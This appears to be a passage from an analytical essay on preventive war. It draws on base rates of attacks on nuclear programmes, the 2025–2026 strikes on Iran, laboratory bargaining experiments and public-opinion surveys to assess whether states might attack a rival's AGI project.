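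The share of pair-years (one programme and one other state in one year) with an attack is far smaller, and it depends heavily on which pairs are included. Monteiro and Debs's appendix lists a ten-year programme with two adversaries for Algeria, a 22-year programme with none for Argentina and a five-year programme with two for Australia. If the 28 programmes lasted fifteen years on average and each had two adversaries, which is a generous round figure, there would be 840 pair-years. Peacetime attacks occurred in six of them, or 0.7 percent: Israel attacked Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 and 2026, and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026. Pairing each programme with 150 other states, most of which had neither the means nor the motive to attack, would lower the rate to about 0.01 percent.

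The attacks were also concentrated in one region. Six of the 28 programmes belonged to states in the Middle East and North Africa other than Israel: Algeria, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. In peacetime, Israel attacked three of those six, and nobody has attacked any of the other 22. Applying the 11 percent average to a new programme would therefore overestimate the danger in, say, South America and underestimate it for an enemy of Israel.

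Countries also try to stop rivals' nuclear programmes by targeting scientists. According to Georgia Tech, at least four countries have targeted scientists working on nine national programmes. Counting these cases, rivals have used violence against about three times as many programmes as they have openly bombed in peacetime.

### Programmes that states gave up

If the threat of attack persuades states to abandon their programmes, a count of attacks will understate how willing their rivals were to strike. Suppose twenty states begin work on a bomb, and fifteen of them have a rival that would certainly attack before they finished. If fourteen of the fifteen stop in time and a rival attacks the one that persists, the count will be one attack in twenty programmes, or 5 percent, even though rivals were ready to attack 75 percent of them.

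Debs and Monteiro built their later theory of nuclear proliferation around this problem. In *Nuclear Politics*, they argue that a state obtains the bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the gain in security would be worth more than the programme costs. It has the opportunity if its rivals would lose more by attacking than by letting it have the bomb. A state with weak conventional forces would gain most from nuclear weapons, but it is also the easiest to attack, so it rarely has the opportunity.

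This leaves two routes to the bomb. A state facing a serious threat can succeed if it is strong enough to inflict heavy losses on an attacker, as the Soviet Union was. It can also succeed if an ally's protection discourages attack but the state doesn't trust that ally to defend all its interests, as with Pakistan and Israel. Debs and Monteiro find no case of a relatively weak state without a nuclear-armed protector obtaining the bomb. In theory such a state could build a bomb in secret and reveal it once it was too late to stop, but they say this has never happened.

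Their theory explains the table better than the idea that bombing works. All six programmes that rivals considered bombing and then spared produced a bomb, while none of the three that Israel attacked has. But rivals spared those six largely because the states that ran them were strong or had powerful friends, which would also have helped the programmes survive a raid, whereas Iraq, Syria and Iran were easier targets.

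It is much harder to show that fear of attack caused any particular state to stop. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, and American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had halted its weapon design work that autumn. The timing suggests that fear of attack played a part, but Libya had been negotiating for years to escape sanctions, and Iran kept enriching uranium. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from their protector, the United States. Monteiro and Debs could not identify any adversary against whom Argentina wanted a bomb, so its decision not to build one can be explained without a threat of attack.

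This argument risks crediting threats with every peaceful outcome. Debs and Monteiro's theory can at least be disproved, because a single weak, unprotected state with a bomb would contradict it. But only a handful of such states have tried hard to build one, and bad management could explain several of the failures. The selection effect therefore shows that 11 percent doesn't measure how many rivals would have attacked a programme if it had continued, but it doesn't show what the right figure is.

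According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of statistical work by Sobek, Foster and Robison, a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons and falls sharply once it has them. Many states gave up their programmes early, before they reached the stage that seems most dangerous.

### Iran at the threshold

Iran reached the nuclear threshold and stayed there for years. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes nuclear latency, the capacity to build nuclear weapons, as a spectrum of technologies and skills. By 2025 Iran was near the top of that spectrum. A 2015 agreement had limited Iran's uranium enrichment, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

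Uranium enriched to 60 percent needs little further work to reach 90 percent. Enrichment removes unwanted uranium-238, and most of the effort goes into the early stages, when there is the most to remove. By the standard formula, a programme that reaches 60 percent has done about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's yardstick of about 42 kilograms per bomb, that was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. A hundred of Iran's more advanced centrifuges could probably do the remaining work for one bomb in about six weeks.

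Governments and inspectors disagreed about whether Iran was using the material to build a weapon. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that her agencies did not think Iran was building one, or that its leader had restarted the programme he suspended in 2003. Israel's government said it had evidence of recent work on weapon components and that Iran could have a bomb within months. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one, but they had long complained that Iran was withholding information. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. RSIS's *Was Iran Denuclearised by the Israeli and US Air Strikes?* (2025) treats the attacks that followed as the culmination of Iran's unwillingness to cooperate with the agency.

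The hidden-investment model does not easily explain why war followed. In the model, visible arming should not lead to war, and inspectors measured Iran's enriched uranium every few months. One plausible answer is that Iran decided how far to take its nuclear programme when attacking it looked much more dangerous than it later did. During 2024 Israel crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such an attack, and then destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

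In their 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. In April and October 2024, Iran and Israel fired directly at each other for the first time, which supplied the history of conflict missing from Fuhrmann and Kreps's profile of a likely target. The attack came eight months after the second exchange. A single case is weak evidence, but this one fits their finding that states are more likely to attack the nuclear programmes of countries they have fought before.

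### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. According to Chatham House's *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* (2025), Israel was trying to keep Iran from getting closer to nuclear weapons. It hit nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists, but also bombed missile bases and killed senior officers. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing Natanz and Fordow, where Iran enriched uranium, and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that it used 14 of its largest earth-penetrating bombs. Fighting stopped on 24 June. Iran's government reported more than a thousand deaths, and Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel, compared with eleven deaths in the raid on Osirak.

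CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* attributes the timing of the American attack to a brief opportunity. Only the United States had bombs capable of destroying the deepest sites, and Iran would almost certainly have rebuilt its air defences. This is "better now than later" reasoning, but the expected decline was in the chance of a successful attack. Levy's conditions include both a coming loss of power and a good chance of winning now, and in June 2025 both favoured an attack.

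Prevention was probably the main reason for the American strikes, since they hit only three nuclear sites and ended at once. It was also a main reason for Israel's campaign. Israel had a second preventive aim, to destroy Iran's missiles, and perhaps also hoped to weaken the government in Tehran. The private records that would show how much each aim mattered are closed.

Estimates of the damage differed from the start. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, while early intelligence assessments and the IAEA's head suggested a setback of perhaps only months, as Davenport (2025) recounts in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The Pentagon soon settled on one to two years. The estimates depend partly on what is being measured, because rebuilding an industry that can enrich uranium on a large scale takes far longer than finishing one bomb from surviving material.

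### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. While the war was under way, Castelli, a non-proliferation researcher at the Istituto Affari Internazionali, judged that it had already gone far beyond the twelve-day war of 2025. The attacks hit nuclear facilities again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). But a theory of prevention has more difficulty explaining the war's wider aims. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The US–Israeli History Behind Their War Against Iran*, which is openly critical of the war, points to Trump's stated desire for regime change.

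Trying to overthrow a government can be a form of prevention. Bombs destroy centrifuges but leave a hostile government with the knowledge to replace them, so an attacker who wants a lasting solution may decide to remove the government. The United States used a version of this reasoning about Iraq in 2003. But Iran in early 2026 was weaker than it had been in decades, and an attacker with other grievances might have attacked because of that weakness. The timing of the attack fits both explanations. Prevention was probably one of several motives for the second war, but there is less reason to call it the main motive than there was for the 2025 war.

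Whether the fighting in 2026 was a second war or a continuation of the first makes little difference to the base rate. Iran already counts as a programme attacked in peacetime, so the figure of three in 28 is the same either way. If the fighting was a continuation, the number of pair-years with a peacetime attack falls from six to four, and the rate from 0.7 to 0.5 percent.

### How much time the first attack bought

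The eight months between the two attacks are poor evidence of how long the first strikes delayed Iran. So short an interval would suggest that the first attack achieved little if the attackers had struck again only because Iran was close to a bomb again. But they had other aims, and the first war had wrecked Iran's defences, which made a second attack easier and so worth launching for a smaller gain.

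The physical evidence is better, but mixed. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been working, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. That damage may well have set back large-scale enrichment by years. Israel also killed people whose skills Iran would need to design a weapon. However, Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, and nobody outside the country can verify how much is left or where it is.

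Inspectors know much less than they did before the first attack. In September 2026 Grossi reported that they had had virtually no access to Iran's nuclear facilities for six months (Israel National News, *IAEA*, 2026). In the quarter before the board's November meeting, they saw only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. They have never visited a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025, because the bombing began the next day, when they were due there. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that an attack could fail if the target list missed a plant.

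The loss of inspections also makes further attacks more likely, if Debs and Monteiro are right that a stronger state attacks more readily on unclear evidence when it thinks it would fail to detect a hidden programme. Israel and the United States have their own intelligence sources, and Israel's killing of so many Iranian officers and scientists suggests that these are very good, but they may still miss a few dozen canisters of uranium.

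Western governments say that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran cites security concerns and an American offer of rewards for information about its programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran may be refusing access to hide work on a bomb, to keep rivals guessing and gain bargaining power, or for the security reasons it gives. It came under attack the day after it declared a new plant, so it has some reason to think that openness will help its enemies choose targets.

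Chatham House warned on the first day of the 2025 war that many in Tehran would want to redouble the effort to build a weapon. Iran has since raised the possibility of enriching uranium to 90 percent (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, 2026). That may be a negotiating threat, and there is no public proof that Iran has decided to build a bomb. How long the first attack delayed Iran's ability to build one depends mainly on where the missing uranium is. If most of it lies under collapsed tunnels that Iran cannot open unnoticed, the delay may be years. If Iran moved it before the strikes and has a small undiscovered plant, the delay may be only months.

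## Laboratory games in which one player is about to gain power

Nobody can find out what Iran would have done if Israel had not attacked in 2025. But in a laboratory game, researchers can set the size of a coming power shift, tell both players about it and repeat the situation hundreds of times. They also see every round that ends peacefully, so they know how many chances to attack there were.

Most of these games are small versions of Fearon's and Powell's models. The rising player proposes how to divide some money, and the declining player either accepts or fights. The players are students, who usually earn $10 to $25 for about an hour.

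### A short future and a long one

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had 72 students divide a dollar in each period. The declining player had a 70 percent chance of winning a fight in the first period and a 30 percent chance in every later one. A fight cost each player 20 cents, and the winner kept the whole dollar in every period until the game ended. The chance that the game continued after each period was 70 percent for half of the students and 30 percent for the rest.

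In the long game the declining player should attack at once, because fighting is worth about $2.13 on average and the best peace is worth only $1.56. In the short game fighting is worth 80 cents, and a first offer of about 73 cents is enough to prevent it.

Each student played everyone else in the session once, and then again. In the second set of games, declining players attacked in the first period 63 percent of the time in the long game and 51 percent in the short one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But rising players in the short game offered only 63 cents on average, and the model predicts a fight after an offer that low. When the offer was at least 70 cents, the difference was much clearer, with attack rates of 61 percent in the long game and 35 percent in the short one.

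### Fighting over twenty tokens

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a simpler game with 470 students in Nanjing. The game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. If there is a fight in either stage, the winner gets all 20 tokens and each player loses 5. Only the declining player can start a fight, so that player has no reason to attack out of fear of being attacked.

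In the basic version, the declining player's chance of winning falls from 80 percent in the first stage to 30 percent in the second. Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5, or 11 tokens, and the rising player can offer at most 10, so the model predicts war. In a second version, the chance starts at 70 percent, so fighting at once is worth only 9 tokens and a large enough offer should keep the peace.

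Declining players attacked in the first stage in 57 percent of rounds in the basic version and 41 percent in the second. As in Tingley's short game, some of the attacks in the second version followed offers that were too low. After an offer of all 10 tokens, declining players attacked 47 percent of the time in the basic version, where they should have attacked, and 25 percent of the time in the second, where they should have accepted.

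Players may have held back because attacking gained them one token on average, worth about three US cents, and carried a one-in-five chance of losing 5 tokens. A cautious person might well prefer a certain 10 tokens. A full first offer followed by nothing also splits the 20 tokens equally, which many players may have thought fair.

Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, fixed the payoffs from fighting instead of leaving them to chance. Seventy Harvard students played national leaders bargaining over a prize of 10 points. A fight in the first stage left each side with 3 points, while a fight in the second left the rising player with 5 and the declining player with 1. In some rounds the rising player's first demand was binding, and in others the player could change it after the power shift.

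War broke out in 20 percent of games with binding demands and 59 percent of games without them. Without them, almost nine in ten wars came in the first stage, so declining players attacked before the shift in about 53 percent of games. That is close to the rate in Nanjing, although the students there were called only "Person A" and "Person B" and heard nothing about countries.

Declining players had good reason to distrust rising players. When Quek's rising players could go back on their first offer, they did so 93 percent of the time. In the basic Nanjing game, rising players offered an average of less than half a token out of ten once they were stronger. Most of these students used all their leverage, as Fearon and Powell assume a rising party will.

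### What changed the rate of attack

Abbink and colleagues changed one feature of the game at a time. The table's last column gives the attack rate after the rising player had offered all 10 tokens in the first stage.

| Version of the Nanjing game | Model predicts | Attacked in first stage | Attacked after full offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | War | 57% | 47% |
| Smaller power shift | Peace | 41% | 25% |
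| Fight costs 1 token each | War | 72% | 65% |
| Fight costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 27% | 8% |
| Players can chat first | War | 29% | 23% |
| Same opponent in all 20 rounds | War | 37% | 33% |
| Rising player's offers are binding | Peace | 44% | – |

The number of tokens that a fight destroyed had the largest effect. When a fight destroyed 18 of the 20 tokens, attacks almost disappeared in the later rounds. Even then, declining players often refused offers of 7 to 9 tokens, which were worth at least as much as a fight. They seem to have insisted on an equal split, and rising players learned to offer it.

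Binding offers helped less in Nanjing than at Harvard. The declining player needed a total of 11 tokens to be as well off as after a fight, and rising players offered less than that in 42 percent of cases. Declining players attacked after 60 percent of those low offers and 32 percent of adequate ones. In Quek's game the declining player needed only 3 points out of 10, so an equal split was more than enough. Binding promises may be of limited use when they have to give the declining player more than half. Being able to make them also did not raise the rising players' earnings in Nanjing, because many rising players offered more than they needed to.

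Quek provides stronger evidence that binding demands themselves made war less likely, because he switched the rule halfway through. The rate of war rose from 22 to 67 percent among students who lost binding demands after the fifth round, and fell from 63 to 25 percent among those who gained them. Hiding each player's cost of war from the other had little effect. This last result has no bearing on Debs and Monteiro's explanation of the Iraq war, because Quek did not hide whether a rival was arming.

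In the Nanjing experiment, letting players chat by text for two minutes cut attacks by about half, although nothing they wrote was binding. This is surprising because the rising player also announced a plan for the second stage in every version, and declining players ignored it. Pairs who could chat often agreed on 5 tokens in each stage. Declining players refused a first offer of 5 tokens 31 percent of the time after chatting, compared with 66 percent in the basic game. Accepting that offer makes sense only if they expect the rising player to share again later, so chatting apparently created some trust that the announcement alone did not.

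A longer future led to more attacks in Tingley's game, and Quek reports that Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas found a similar effect in a different one. In Nanjing, however, players attacked less when they met the same opponent for 20 rounds. The results differ because power shifted only once in Tingley's long game, so a longer future meant more time spent as the weaker side. In Nanjing the balance of power reset every round, and players could reward or punish their opponent's earlier actions. A great power that sees a rival overtaking it is usually in a situation closer to Tingley's game.

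Economic prospects may matter too. In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) had 296 students in Jinan play 21 periods in fixed pairs while one player's strength rose steadily and the other's fell. Either player could accept an equal split of a prize or challenge it. A challenge destroyed a tenth of the prize and divided the rest according to strength. When challenging was profitable, declining players did so 78 percent of the time if the prize was shrinking, 68 percent if it was constant and 55 percent if it was growing. The standard model predicts 100 percent in all three cases. Their overall rates imply that they challenged less than 10 percent of the time when it was unprofitable.

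These challenges were not strictly preventive, because each one settled a single period and did nothing to stop the power shift. They are better evidence of how people use an advantage while they have it. In the last eight periods, when rising players were clearly stronger, they challenged even more often, 75 to 90 percent of the time.

In March 2026, two of the Nanjing researchers registered a follow-up with 360 planned participants, *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (Dong and Huang 2026). They predict that moderate trade ties will lead to attacks, because such ties speed up the rising player's gains by more than that player can compensate for. They expect deep ties to prevent attacks by making conflict more costly and giving the declining player an effective sanction.

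### From students to governments

Declining players attacked in 53 to 63 percent of games in Tingley's long version, the basic Nanjing version and Quek's version without binding demands, although the model predicts that they always will. In the other Nanjing versions where the model predicts war, the rate ranged from 29 to 72 percent. Outside the laboratory, rivals have attacked only 11 percent of nuclear programmes in peacetime. These findings are compatible, because the researchers chose odds that made attacking profitable and gave the declining player no way to arm, find an ally or recover. Most real declining states can do at least one of these things, so the laboratory rates do not show how often real states attack.

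The small stakes probably raise attack rates as well. In the basic Nanjing game, each player received 5 tokens at the start of a round, exactly enough to cover the cost of a fight, so nobody could end a round below zero. If attacks become rare when a fight costs 9 tokens, they may be rarer still when it could destroy a city. However, this is an extrapolation that no experiment can ethically test, and a real government may also value what it could lose by waiting far more than a student values a few yuan.

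Practice is another difference between the students and political leaders. In Tingley's first set of games, the overall rates of attack were almost the same whether the future was long (54 percent) or short (55 percent), and a gap appeared only in the second set. When offers were generous, the rates differed from the start (43 against 24 percent), so the students were not acting at random, but they came closer to the model's predictions as they gained experience. Political leaders have advisers and far more time to think than a student at a computer, but they rarely face this decision more than once.

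The results are stronger evidence about what makes an attack more or less likely. Players attacked more often when the shift in power was larger, when fighting cost less and when promises could be broken, as the bargaining models predict. The researchers had assigned these conditions at random or by session, so a player's character or history can't explain the pattern. But the attack rate always changed gradually, whereas the models predict a jump from no attacks to an attack every time. If governments behave at all similarly, a single war or a single peaceful decline is weak evidence about whether the conditions for a preventive attack were present.

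### Public support for striking a nuclear programme

The games don't specify who the rival is. Survey experiments do, but respondents have nothing at stake in their answers. In 2013 the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published the best-known example, with about 2,000 British and American adults. Each person read about a country that would soon have its first nuclear bomb and said whether their own country should attack its nuclear sites. The researchers randomly varied whether the country developing the bomb was a democracy.

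About a third of the British respondents supported attacking a non-democracy, and about a fifth supported attacking a democracy. Among Americans, just over half supported attacking a non-democracy and roughly two-fifths supported attacking a democracy. Respondents found a nuclear-armed democracy less threatening and had more moral objections to attacking it. This fits Schweller's view that democracies accommodate a rising democracy.

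Later work complicates that reading. In 2018 Mark Bell and Kai Quek, who also ran the Harvard games, reported that people in China, too, were more reluctant to attack a democracy, so the attitude is not limited to voters in democracies. That year Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey showed that telling people a country is a democracy also changes their guesses about its wealth and location, so some of the apparent effect of democracy may come from those guesses.

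Every respondent in Tomz and Weeks's survey read about the same coming shift in power, so the results can't show how much the shift itself increased support for an attack. Jiang and colleagues came a little closer with a survey of 813 Americans, who thought conflict between the United States and China more likely after reading a gloomy economic forecast than after reading a hopeful one. But these respondents were predicting what the two governments would do, not saying whether they themselves would support an attack. The laboratory games isolate the effect of the shift itself.

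## Whether states would attack a rival's AI project

Respondents to Tomz and Weeks's survey knew roughly what a nuclear bomb does. Nobody knows as much about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or about superintelligence, which would far exceed it. Some analysts think the first state to build such a system could dominate all others, which would give its rivals a strong reason to attack while they still could. Others doubt that power would shift so far or so fast. Both sides argue mostly by analogy with nuclear weapons, because there is no set of past AI projects from which to calculate a base rate of attacks.

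The debate is mainly about the United States and China, and either could be the declining party. If the United States is about to build AGI first, China expects to lose power. If the United States already has AGI and China is catching up, the United States expects to lose its monopoly.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict that states will disable any project that seems likely to give a rival sole control of superintelligence. They expect the methods to range from covert interference to physical attack. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

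Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that other states would have reason to act whether or not a rival could control its superintelligence. A rival in control of one could overpower them, and a rival that lost control would expose everybody to the AI itself. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates this prediction from their recommendation that governments rely on the threat of sabotage. The recommendation assumes that a state has less reason to bid for dominance if it expects to fail. The United States and China might then develop AI more slowly and stay roughly level.

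Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden weapons programmes gives this idea some support, since a believable threat of attack can stop a state from arming if its rivals can see what it is doing. The Cold War analogy is weaker. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr points out that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being hit, which made striking first pointless. The sabotage proposal instead requires states to be ready to strike first. A closer precedent is the period when the Soviet Union was building its first atomic bomb and the United States did not attack.

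Mazarr also doubts that the threat is believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have reliable enough intelligence to justify starting a war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to such critics that intelligence agencies and military cyber units routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to AI's importance as American ones. This is persuasive evidence that states would prepare to attack, but states don't always carry out the attacks they prepare. The Joint Chiefs prepared a plan to bomb China's nuclear sites in 1963, and no president used it.

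Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that the threat slows AI by six months or more. But the second step already includes a delay of that length, so the first two estimates alone imply a 42 percent chance of one.

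That looks high compared with the nuclear record. Rivals openly attacked 11 percent of nuclear programmes in peacetime. The share is closer to a third if we include attacks on scientists, and this is the fairer comparison because Delaney includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage. However, the three states that rivals openly attacked were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons, while China and the United States both have them.

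### Why RAND analysts expect war to be unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They apply four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the final version:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well an attack or other preventive action would work
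- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. All four expectations resemble conditions on Levy's list.

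The paper works through three scenarios for a preventive attack. Its final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the finding that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits the record of attacks on nuclear programmes, even though a state without AGI has more to fear than a state that has it. Only Israel and the United States have openly attacked a nuclear programme in peacetime, and both already had nuclear weapons. Egypt in 1967 and South Korea in 1991, which had none, considered attacking a rival's programme but held back. A state that already has the new weapon is usually stronger, so it loses less by attacking.

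The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49, which is evidence against states attacking a rival's AI project. Israel and the United States attacked nuclear programs only in states they could easily defeat. A state with a monopoly on AGI might therefore be much more willing to attack a weak newcomer than to attack another great power.

Burdette and Demelash give no figure for "low," so it is hard to compare with Delaney's 42 percent. The forecasts also cover different events. If China and the United States spent years interfering with each other's computer systems but never went to war, Hendrycks and Burdette could both claim to have been right.

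### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Fearon's 1995 article showed how an expected shift in power can cause war. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to shift power between nuclear-armed states enough to cause one.

Fearon says AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence only if it let a state destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them, or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right on the first attempt, and the attacker could not rehearse it under real conditions. Even a brilliant AI would struggle to estimate the odds of success. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and isolate its control systems from outside networks.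 Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be even harder to build.

If he is right, economic growth matters less than it did in 1914. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. In Powell's terms, a nuclear state that falls far behind can still guarantee itself a good deal by threatening to fight, so it has less to fear from waiting and less reason to launch a preventive attack. A rival's nuclear weapons also make it dangerous to bomb that rival's data centres.

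Fearon also objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He says the only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere at once. But he accepts that AGI could make today's nuclear forces less secure until their owners adapt, and that fear of a first strike could be dangerous in a crisis. He takes no position on AI systems that pursue their own aims.

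Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see reasons both for and against expecting a state to attack a rival's AI project. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself in an "intelligence explosion", with each generation helping to build a better one.

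The Cuban crisis supports only part of that argument. President Kennedy accepted a serious risk of war, but he chose a blockade and then a deal over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted. American aircraft had also photographed the missiles, which were plainly weapons, whereas a data centre has many peaceful uses and a photograph of one reveals little about what its computers are doing.

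Rendall and colleagues also worry that an AI race could make the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, notes that the two sides might then attack each other's AI industries even if AI had not caused the war. Most attacks on nuclear programmes also came during wars that had begun for other reasons. An AI project may therefore be in more danger from a war over Taiwan than from a rival's decision to stop it.

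### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could persuade its adversaries that they would survive even if it gained overwhelming power. Under this strategy, which they call restraint, the United States could keep its lead in AI but would have to make a believable promise not to use that lead to threaten another country's existence.

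One method is to send a costly signal, such as a public promise that the government would damage its reputation by breaking. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles, one of which they call the power shift problem. The penalty for breaking the promise has to deter the United States after it has gained its new power, when it may no longer care about penalties that seem large today. A trillion dollars might matter little to an economy that AI had made many times larger. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but they may have no leverage left. American voters might not punish a president who gained by breaking a promise to a rival. A government with aggressive plans could therefore make the promise, wait and then break it.

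The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A new government may want different things, and the prospect of dominance may change what the present one wants, so even a sincere promise is poor evidence about the future. Vladimir Putin's government, for example, broke the promise that Boris Yeltsin's had made in the Budapest Memorandum.

Patell and Guest's other method, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, makes the threatening action difficult or impossible. In a possible example from Delaney, the United States could write into its AI's rules that the system must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a new AI without that safeguard. If this worked, it would deal with both obstacles, because it would not depend on what a future president wanted. But the United States may be unwilling to bind itself so tightly, and its rivals would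 need a way to check that the rule was in place. Parties that control one AI together would face a similar problem.

A state can reassure a rival about its intentions much more easily if the rival is also unsure whether the state will gain a decisive advantage from AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that China assigns a 50 percent chance to each of three propositions: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will obtain it, and that the United States would then destroy China's independence. The chance of all three is 12.5 percent. If losing its independence would be ten times as bad for China as the war an attack would bring, and an attack would certainly work, China should attack at any probability above 10 percent. If American restraint lowered the third figure to 25 percent, the chance of all three would fall to about 6 percent, and China would no longer have a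 reason to attack. If China were certain of the first two propositions, restraint would have to lower the third figure below 10 percent.

A promise by the United States to use its AI with restraint does not reassure a rival that expects the United States to lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the most important danger of an AI race, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list it among the reasons a state might sabotage a rival's project. Only evidence that the AI is safe, or an agreement to slow down, would remove that motive.

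### Whether leaders expect a decisive shift

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it really is. A leader who wrongly expects to be helpless within two years has the same motive to strike as one who is right. So even if Fearon is right about what AGI can do, his argument will prevent war only if leaders in Beijing and Washington agree with it.

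Chinese leaders do not seem to expect a sudden defeat. According to Mazarr, Chinese experts in most reports see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the most capable model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's methods can reach superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China may be content to follow closely behind and adopt AGI more effectively. In that case it would gain more from spying on American laboratories than from damaging them.

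These beliefs could change, and American officials may help change them. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing defeats itself. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both are true, a state that is falling behind has a strong reason to fight before the race ends.

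Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AI may become can prepare for it, but they are also more likely to consider attacking a rival. Keeping them ignorant would be a poor solution because they might then learn the truth during a crisis.

### How much a rival can see

Parts of an AI project are easy to see because large data centres need land, electricity and chips from a few suppliers. But a rival most wants to know how capable the AI is and what its owner plans to do with it, and it can't learn either from the buildings. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that external signs alone could show whether a state is using its computing power for civilian or military purposes.

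AI also has no clear marker like a nuclear test or 90 percent enriched uranium, so a state could enlarge its projects gradually and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter, and that a rival could begin with minor interference to show where its limit lies. Mazarr expects the uncertainty to be dangerous because each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia and be ready to act on a mistake. The mistaken attack on Iraq in 2003 gives some support to his view.

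In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives is the main danger, so a quicker and more open race might be safer. Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security to keep up.

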